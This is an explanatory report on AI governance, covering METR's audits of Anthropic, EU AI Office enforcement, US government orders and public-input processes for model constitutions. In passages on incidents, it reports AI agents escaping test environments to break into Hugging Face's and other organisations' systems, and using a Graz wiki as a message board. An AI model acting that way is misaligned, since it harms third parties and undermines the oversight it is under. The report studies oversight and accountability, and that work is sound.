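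For the other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

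The lightweight October review had no redactions, but the public had to take much of the deeper November assessment on trust. This is partly unavoidable, since an auditor who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also hard for outsiders to judge, because keeping a technique from rivals may slow a dangerous race and certainly protects Anthropic's business. A second auditor with the same access could at least say whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

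### Can a developer's chosen auditor be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as a conflict of interest.

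Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has filed the document it needs to sell shares to the public. US law requires an independent accountant to audit the financial statements in such a filing, but lets Anthropic set its own terms for METR's work on catastrophic risk.

METR's published work is some evidence against outright capture. A compliant auditor would be unlikely to call its host's risk report "far from adequate" or publicise a miscounted survey answer. But METR's reviews in May, October and November all criticised Anthropic's evidence or its threshold and then agreed that the risk was low. An honest auditor would reach that conclusion if the risk really was low. So might one that felt free to criticise the methods of a company it was friendly with, but not to call the company dangerous. We cannot tell from the published reviews which explanation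 is correct.

Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit funded by donors, so it fits the financial criterion better than a firm funded by audit fees would. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since 2025 it has had a partnership with the company to bring Claude to business customers, which gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Rules about equity and financial dependence cover neither this kind of conflict nor friendships.

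Using several evaluators helps with independence and staffing. Six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, and will have to rely on AI tools and Anthropic's employees to choose which ones to read. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access. If a test is repeatable, a second team can check the first team's results, and the public has less need to take them on trust.

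Standards would make it easier to see what an audit had covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Under such a scheme, readers could see that METR's October review and November assessment were not equivalent, even though METR wrote both.

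Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until there is one, an auditor's verdict rests largely on judgement, so Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence for other researchers to debate and use to develop better methods. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. Each position is reasonable for some kinds of evidence. Details that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret, but the wording and sample size of a staff survey hardly need protection.

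None of these remedies addresses Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the state, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. Anthropic, however, can end METR's access at any time, and any other company that volunteers for independent evaluation can do the same to its evaluator. METR could then publicise its removal, which would embarrass Anthropic, but only a public authority with a legal right to appoint the auditor could make Anthropic readmit one.

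## Oversight by regulators, legislatures and courts

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to appoint experts to examine a foundation model, require the developer to give them access, and fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office does this work for the Commission and has so far mostly asked questions. The US government has acted more forcefully but has disclosed little about the terms.

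### What the AI Office can do

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model makes it much easier to break into hospital networks than its developer admits. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the provision that lets the European Commission demand the documentation the AI Act already requires, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. Draft procedural rules also cover the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

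The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. Its *Article 93* page also lists orders to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the article doesn't require such an evaluation for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate.

A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. This could get a model changed quickly, but the public would not take part in the negotiation.

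The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit for companies that withhold information or access, but the official text sets the same limit for them as for companies that break the Act's other rules.

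These powers are less useful against ordinary bad advice. The Act's rules on systemic risk concern large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that tells people having asthma attacks to wait could hurt many of them without fitting this description. The AI Office could check the developer's documentation but would probably struggle to make the developer improve the chatbot's medical advice, so a patient would have a better chance of getting help from a medical-device regulator or a court.

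### From the first requests to talk of a recall

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August, so the other date in circulation, 29 August, cannot be right. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

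The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it still does not answer.

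Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the safety questions. She said some had not received them because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems, had to answer formal questions or were only in dialogue with the Commission.

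On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they confirmed it, so without the filing date the public could not check whether the company had reported on time.

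On 11 September, Regnier told developers to get their house in order and warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had started sending formal questions less than three weeks earlier.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' risks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had sent the companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked how they had changed their safety practices after the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

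The requests raise the question of whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to such activity and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

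Scannell's reading would leave the AI Office powerless over some of the most serious incidents so far. The Commission's reading is more useful, but it still allows the Office to act only after a model has escaped its test environment. A regulator would need a different law to inspect that environment beforehand. If the Commission fines a company over such an incident, the EU's courts will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

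In Bovens's terms, the AI Office has made companies explain themselves but has not yet imposed consequences. This pace is not unusual. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers under the Digital Services Act, but that none of its early cases against platforms led to a fine in the first year.

### Complaints and tip-offs

The AI Office has opened three channels for people who know or suspect that a company is breaking the Act.

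| Channel | Who can use it | What the report can be about | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | An AI system that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Businesses that build on someone else's model | The developer of that model | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | The developer's models, or systems the AI Office supervises | Yes |

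A patient could use the Complaint Tool to complain about ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the application. The tool mainly covers such cases, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, so a complaint about a start-up's chatbot running on OpenAI's model would normally go to a national authority. The patient would also have to allege a breach of the Act, such as a chatbot posing as a human nurse, and dangerous advice is not necessarily a breach.

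Anyone who complains to the European Commission about a model must give their name and contact details. PPC Land reports that the Commission uses these details to assess whether a person is entitled to complain. The Commission gives each business that complains a reference number and promises to examine what it sends, but this may do little to reassure a start-up whose product depends on the company it is complaining about.

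The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable of the three, because employees can know things that testing would not reveal, such as whether managers ignored a warning. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can anonymously submit documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that the tool opened before August 2026, when legal protection from employer retaliation would begin. Even if encryption hides a sender's name, a document that only a few people have seen may identify them.

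### Who oversees the AI Office?

The AI Office is an unelected part of the European Commission. National governments nominate the members of the Commission, and the European Parliament approves them as a body. Parliament can dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it is very unlikely to do so over the handling of one AI model. Its everyday tools are questions, hearings and the budget, which work badly if members do not know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, for example, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post, although an earlier Euractiv headline said that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

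The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, helps the AI Office and also puts pressure on it. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company. Under Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, it can also prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert about a systemic risk. The Commission may decline in either case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts warned Virkkunen in October that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

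The Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as co-chairs. It also adopted its rules of procedure and discussed whether to work on AI companions or agents. It is too early to judge its influence. National governments sit on a separate AI Board, which the Office must consult before it evaluates a model.

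The courts protect companies better than they protect the public. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and consider its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A member of the public who thinks the Commission should have acted against a company is in a much weaker position, because EU courts generally hear challenges to a decision only from those it concerns directly and individually.

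### The United States: quick action and secret terms

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that the order cited national security and affected users in Europe and elsewhere. The European Commission was assessing the practical effects and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. European businesses that lost access could not vote in the United States and had no obvious way to contest the order.

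The Commerce Department did with one order what the AI Office has only threatened to do. It used export controls, which were not written for chatbots, and Anthropic did not restore the models until 1 July. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the overall result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

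Testing models before release lets a government ask for changes before anyone gets hurt. But when the terms of the testing are secret, outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or whether they treat different companies' models alike. A developer that objects may also hesitate to sue a government that will soon be testing its next model.

Congress could create a government-run version of such a system. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and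 make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. These evaluators would have a more secure position than METR has at Anthropic, because the company could not remove them.

None of these proposals is law, and bills not passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. This is a rare case of voters affecting who oversees AI, but the president, who controls the pre-release framework, was not on the ballot.

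The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is using its existing powers. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the FTC has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and that on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's published safety promises could become evidence against it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

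Courts can provide oversight that does not depend on the government's priorities. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, which the nonprofit considers a crime under California's hacking law. OpenAI calls the suit baseless. If the case goes far enough, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, but a settlement could keep them out of public view.

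| Process | Can the public see the decision? | Who can contest it? | Can voters remove those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The law and some announcements, but not companies' answers or incident reports | Mainly the company, at a hearing and in court | Indirectly, through national governments and the European Parliament |
| US pre-release access | The executive order, but not the framework's terms | The company, at some risk to its relations with the government | At a presidential election, though Donald Trump cannot stand again |
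| FTC investigation | That it exists, and any later lawsuit or settlement | The company, before the FTC and in court | Indirectly, through the president who nominates its members and the Senate that confirms them |
| Bills in Congress | Yes, including votes | Anyone can lobby against a bill; those it affects can challenge the resulting law | Yes |

### Too few staff, and too close to the companies

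Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced, with a small unit for the riskiest models and very few independent evaluators. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising foundation models by 2030. Pour Demain, other organisations and two members of the European Parliament also signed an open letter to EU leaders pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Office therefore needs staff who can detect when a developer misstates how much computing power it used.

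The Commission has started to address the shortage of specialists. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is adding staff. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both. One regulator for the whole EU also needs fewer specialists than 27 national ones, some of which, Christoph notes, have been slow to enforce data protection law. This suggests that the shortage can be fixed, at least if governments are willing to pay for it.

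Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A regulator that depends on companies to explain their technology is vulnerable to this. The AI Office promises more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice, while others can expect more requests for information. In August it exempted some developers from its safety questions because it was already talking to them. A developer with a large Brussels office will find it easier to keep talking to the AI Office than a small developer will.

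Informal talks can also be the fastest way to learn about a new risk, and a regulator that refused to speak to developers would make worse rules. The October requests are some evidence against capture, since the Office did not accept what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Outsiders could judge the risk of capture more easily if the Office published a list of its meetings with developers and, once a case closed, the questions it had asked.

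### What governments leave out about their own AI

Secrecy can protect officials as well as companies. Confidentiality has good uses, such as hiding an unpatched security flaw or a whistleblower's name. But publishing the date OpenAI filed its report about the Graz wiki would not help an attacker, and it would show whether the Commission had been slow to respond.

Governments also use AI, and they disclose this use selectively. In November 2025, Canada published a register of AI systems across its federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) covers all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. Some of the others may not use AI, but readers cannot tell which ones use it and failed to report it.

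Officials use 86% of the registered systems internally, for tasks such as summarising documents and searching legal databases. But some affect the public directly. For example, the border agency's SSAName3 uses 28 banks of personal data to help flag high-risk travellers and goods. A traveller stopped because of it could learn from the register that the system exists, but the researchers found that entries generally include little about how staff weigh a system's output against their own judgement.

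Of the entries, 24.4% do not specify what data the system uses. Few describe how staff learn to interpret its results or recognise its failures. Many describe benefits, such as speed, but no possible errors. According to one entry, software can verify identity documents "when certain criteria are met". An applicant can learn very little from this about what happens when a photograph is blurred.

The register shows that outside vendors developed 38.1% of the systems and that Microsoft alone accounts for 46, which is in some tension with the government's talk of "sovereign AI". Without the register, researchers would have had to piece these figures together from contracts and freedom-of-information requests.

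Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes systems visible but not contestable. This is a fair description of the register, but they studied its entries, not the systems or the staff who use them. Some of the missing information may be in the impact assessments that Canada has required for automated decision systems since 2019. The register could still link each system to its assessment and explain how to appeal a decision that relied on it. Governments are in a weak position to demand complete disclosures from OpenAI if their own disclosure forms have no field for errors.

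### When the overseers change

A law that gives officials power over AI will remain in force when other officials take over. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines this problem for AI that governments use in their own decisions. To make such AI legally defensible, a government adds written criteria, records and reviews, which pass some actions and flag others. An honest government can use these checks to catch unlawful decisions, but a successor that wants to weaken democracy can use them to learn which actions will pass.

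Peterson imagines a government that turns a regulatory agency against its opponents. If human officers run the agency, the government has to persuade many of them to apply the rules selectively, and some may refuse or talk to the press. If a language model reviews the decisions, officials can keep revising their justifications until one passes.

In Peterson's model, an autocratic successor can succeed through open abuse, with probability *F*₀, or through quiet erosion that stays within the rules, with probability

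*p* = 1 − e^(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*₀ + *ηxs*

Here *x* is the share of government activity that passes through the system, and *s* is how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. The factor *η* measures how easily insiders can exploit the system, and *μ*₀ is the vulnerability that exists without it. The probability that at least one method succeeds is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−*μ*)

Standardisation makes open abuse easier to detect, so it lowers *F*₀. But it also raises *μ*, because officials who learn what passes in one office can reuse the trick elsewhere. Peterson assumes that the first improvements deter the most open abuse and later ones add less. Under that assumption, further standardisation can start to do more harm than good. With invented figures (*μ*₀ = 0 and *ηx* = 0.5), the result might look like this:

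| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet erosion succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 39% | 44% |

Some standardisation makes the country safer in this example, but complete standardisation leaves it worse off than none. The paper contains no evidence on how often this happens, and different figures would give a different answer. Peterson does not argue against keeping records. When the model treats how well outsiders can audit decisions separately from how standardised the criteria are, better auditing always reduces the risk.

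The model concerns governments' own use of AI, so it applies only by analogy to their power over companies, but the analogy is still worrying. A government that can make a developer withdraw an AI model on national security grounds, under terms nobody else can read, could threaten to do so because a chatbot's answers embarrass it. Nothing suggests that this was the reason for the June order against Anthropic, but secret terms would make such a motive hard to detect. Leaving the power with companies would not be democratic either, since voters cannot remove their executives.

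Peterson proposes limiting how many attempts political leaders can put through a review, separating the people who evaluate a decision from those who carry it out, and making harmful decisions quick to contest and reverse. A comparable rule for the power to withdraw a model might require the government to publish its reasons within days and let a court suspend the order. The government could keep the details of a security flaw confidential, as long as the judge could see them.

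## Using public input to write a model's rules

A developer can ask the public how its model should behave even if no law requires it. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, and trained a model on the answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this model was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Their paper shows who made each decision and where people's opinions could get lost.

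The method builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model with a written set of principles, called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Further training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The older approach is to pay people to choose between answers, without recording their reasons. People can vote on written principles, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues are also easier for the public to understand and debate.

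### From opinions to statements

The researchers used a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let them match the sample by race. They turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the same figure suggests that the filter may have excluded a large minority of adults, some of whom now have to deal with a chatbot when they contact their clinic or bank.

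Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used a version of Polis, an open-source website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, they required participants to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding their own.

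The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. (The paper gives an average of 34, which does not match its totals.) The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left only 275. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it.

The researchers judged a statement relevant if a change to the model's principles could achieve what it asked for. They deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything. This was a reasonable technical decision in 2023, but it removed a serious question about privacy before anybody could vote on it. The question has since become practical because some AI agents can send email.

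Participants cast an average of about 38 votes each on 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on only about one statement in seven. They also could not ask what a statement meant or argue with its author. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting people deliberate could have produced "a more reflective public voice".

### How Polis measures agreement

If Polis ranked statements by total support, a large group of like-minded people could outvote a small one every time. It therefore sorts participants into opinion groups before it ranks anything. The software places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides the map using *k*-means, the clustering method that Clio applies to conversations. In Anthropic's exercise it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.)

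For each group, Polis estimates the probability *P* that a randomly chosen member would agree with a statement:

*P* = (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the two added numbers. Without any votes, the estimate is one half, and a few early votes cannot push it to an extreme. If three people vote and all agree, for example, the estimate is 80% instead of 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the statement's score:

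score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ

Here are two invented statements, leaving out the small correction:

| Statement | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.43 |
| Y | 65% | 68% | 66.5% | 0.44 |

X has the higher mean, but Y wins because most of group 2 does not support X. With 100 votes from each group, the correction would change the scores only slightly, to 0.42 and 0.44.

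The difference can be much larger when groups are unequal in size. Suppose everyone in Anthropic's larger group and 45% of the smaller group had supported a statement. About 81% of all participants would then have supported it, but its score would have been 0.45.

A user of the software pointed out on GitHub that the score counts a "pass" the same as a "disagree", so people who pass because they do not understand a statement lower its score as much as its opponents do. The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups but only 0.52 if there are four.

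### Turning votes into a constitution

To decide which public statements scored high enough to include, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk of the training going wrong. But the number of ideas in the company's document then determined how much of the public's advice the researchers used.

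The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups. The median statement scored 0.70, so many were probably close to the cutoff. If votes were spread evenly, each statement got about 50 votes from the smaller group, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Chance probably determined whether some statements were included in the constitution.

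Three researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging stopped an idea from gaining extra weight just because many people had submitted it. But the researchers gave no extra weight to the principles people cared about most, and Polis had not asked participants how strongly they felt.

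The public constitution leaves the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and nobody voted on which principles should take priority. For example, it favours clear and concise answers, but also the response least likely to give information without high confidence that it is valid. A chatbot advising someone with chest pain may have to choose between a short instruction and a careful explanation of what is uncertain.

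### What the training changed

By the researchers' count, about half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the random seeds.

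| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness", as judged by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

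The public's principles did not make the model less capable. Elo points measure how often one competitor beats another, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time. The paper calls the last set of human ratings "harmfulness" in its table but "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model came out ahead, though the difference is small.

The clearest benefit is lower bias. The BBQ test asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles did so less than the comparison model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The principle about accessibility may explain that improvement, but with only one pair of models, chance differences in training could also explain it.

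The researchers also compared both models' answers to political survey questions with those of real Americans. The model with the public's constitution matched every group less closely, from very conservative to very liberal, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so the weaker match does not mean the model failed to follow their wishes. It answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

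Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether a model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, also noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle. The experiment therefore shows that different rules can produce different behaviour, but not that participants got the behaviour they voted for. The researchers could have tested this by showing participants answers from both models and asking which ones matched what they had in mind.

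The model with the public's constitution was for research, but a small part of the exercise reached a product. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research.

### What OpenAI did with its answers

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". The teams tested ways for people to discuss and agree on rules, but OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. The programme produced prototypes and led to an OpenAI "collective alignment" team in 2024, but it did not lead to a specific change in ChatGPT.

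OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that led to changes, at least in writing. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, rather than voting on principles. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

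This figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than the content of the Model Spec.

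Both a researcher and an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the rules. The AI could handle far more answers, but the researcher could pick up subtleties it missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

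According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica for adults. Some caution was defensible, because a participant who ranks a single political message has no reason to consider what would happen if somebody ordered a million of them, each aimed at a different voter. But OpenAI could have explained this problem to the participants and asked them again. It also did not show them the final proposals, so they could not object if OpenAI had misunderstood their views.

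Changing the Model Spec also changes only how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The study did not measure whether ChatGPT's answers moved closer to the participants' preferences afterwards. OpenAI still supports the approach, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism in which the company is investing.

### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

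Meta works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups and then answer the survey again. This addresses one of the objections to Polis, because people hear each other's reasons and researchers can see whether opinions changed.

Meta's first forum on generative AI involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A second, in October 2024, involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In November 2025, for a third forum, Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal to ask 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

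It is hard to tell what Meta's community forums on AI changed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), then Meta's governance director, presented the first results and said that Meta's teams had been reviewing them because they could help plan future work. Meta now says that it uses findings from the forums to "inform product and policy decisions", which could be true even if the findings changed none of those decisions. Stanford publishes the results, so outsiders can see what participants recommended, but they cannot match the recommendations to particular features that Meta added or dropped.

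The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) went on to build a much larger project, the Global Dialogues. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports that the project held six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. CIP developed one round, on AI agents, with the companies that took part in the industry-wide forum. CIP says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes, among others, used the findings to question their assumptions and decide what to test.

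CIP also runs Weval, which turns people's priorities into tests of AI models. CIP says these tests influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but it does not name a model that changed or describe the change. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners. These partnerships may give CIP more influence, but they also give it a reason to overstate that influence.

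Public input has an advantage when it takes the form of tests rather than principles, because outsiders can run tests on any model they can query. In India, the group SimPPL used Weval to test models' answers on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. A developer can ignore the results, but keeping them from the public is harder than shelving a list of proposed principles.

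### Did the public help write Claude's constitution?

There is no sign that a public input process shaped the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, though some ideas from the 2023 exercise may have survived. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but mentions no survey or vote. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, list several Claude models as authors and thank external reviewers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, noticed that the acknowledgements list these outside contributors. Anthropic describes asking its own models for their views, but no comparable step for its users.

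Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the two lead authors, said in a March talk at Yale Law School that very few people write such documents, with input from others in the company. Carlsmith, who was speaking personally and not for Anthropic, would rather look to elected governments for the democratic will than to "something like a focus group", but added that even American democracy could not represent everyone affected, because many live in other countries.

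The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to use. Anthropic's old constitution was a list of separate principles, which is what a Polis vote produces. The new one explains how Claude should weigh different considerations, and Willison puts it at over 35,000 tokens. A one-sentence statement with 90% support has no obvious place in it. Carlsmith also concedes that readers often cannot tell from the text what Claude will do in a particular case, so people voting on a passage would not know exactly what they were voting for.

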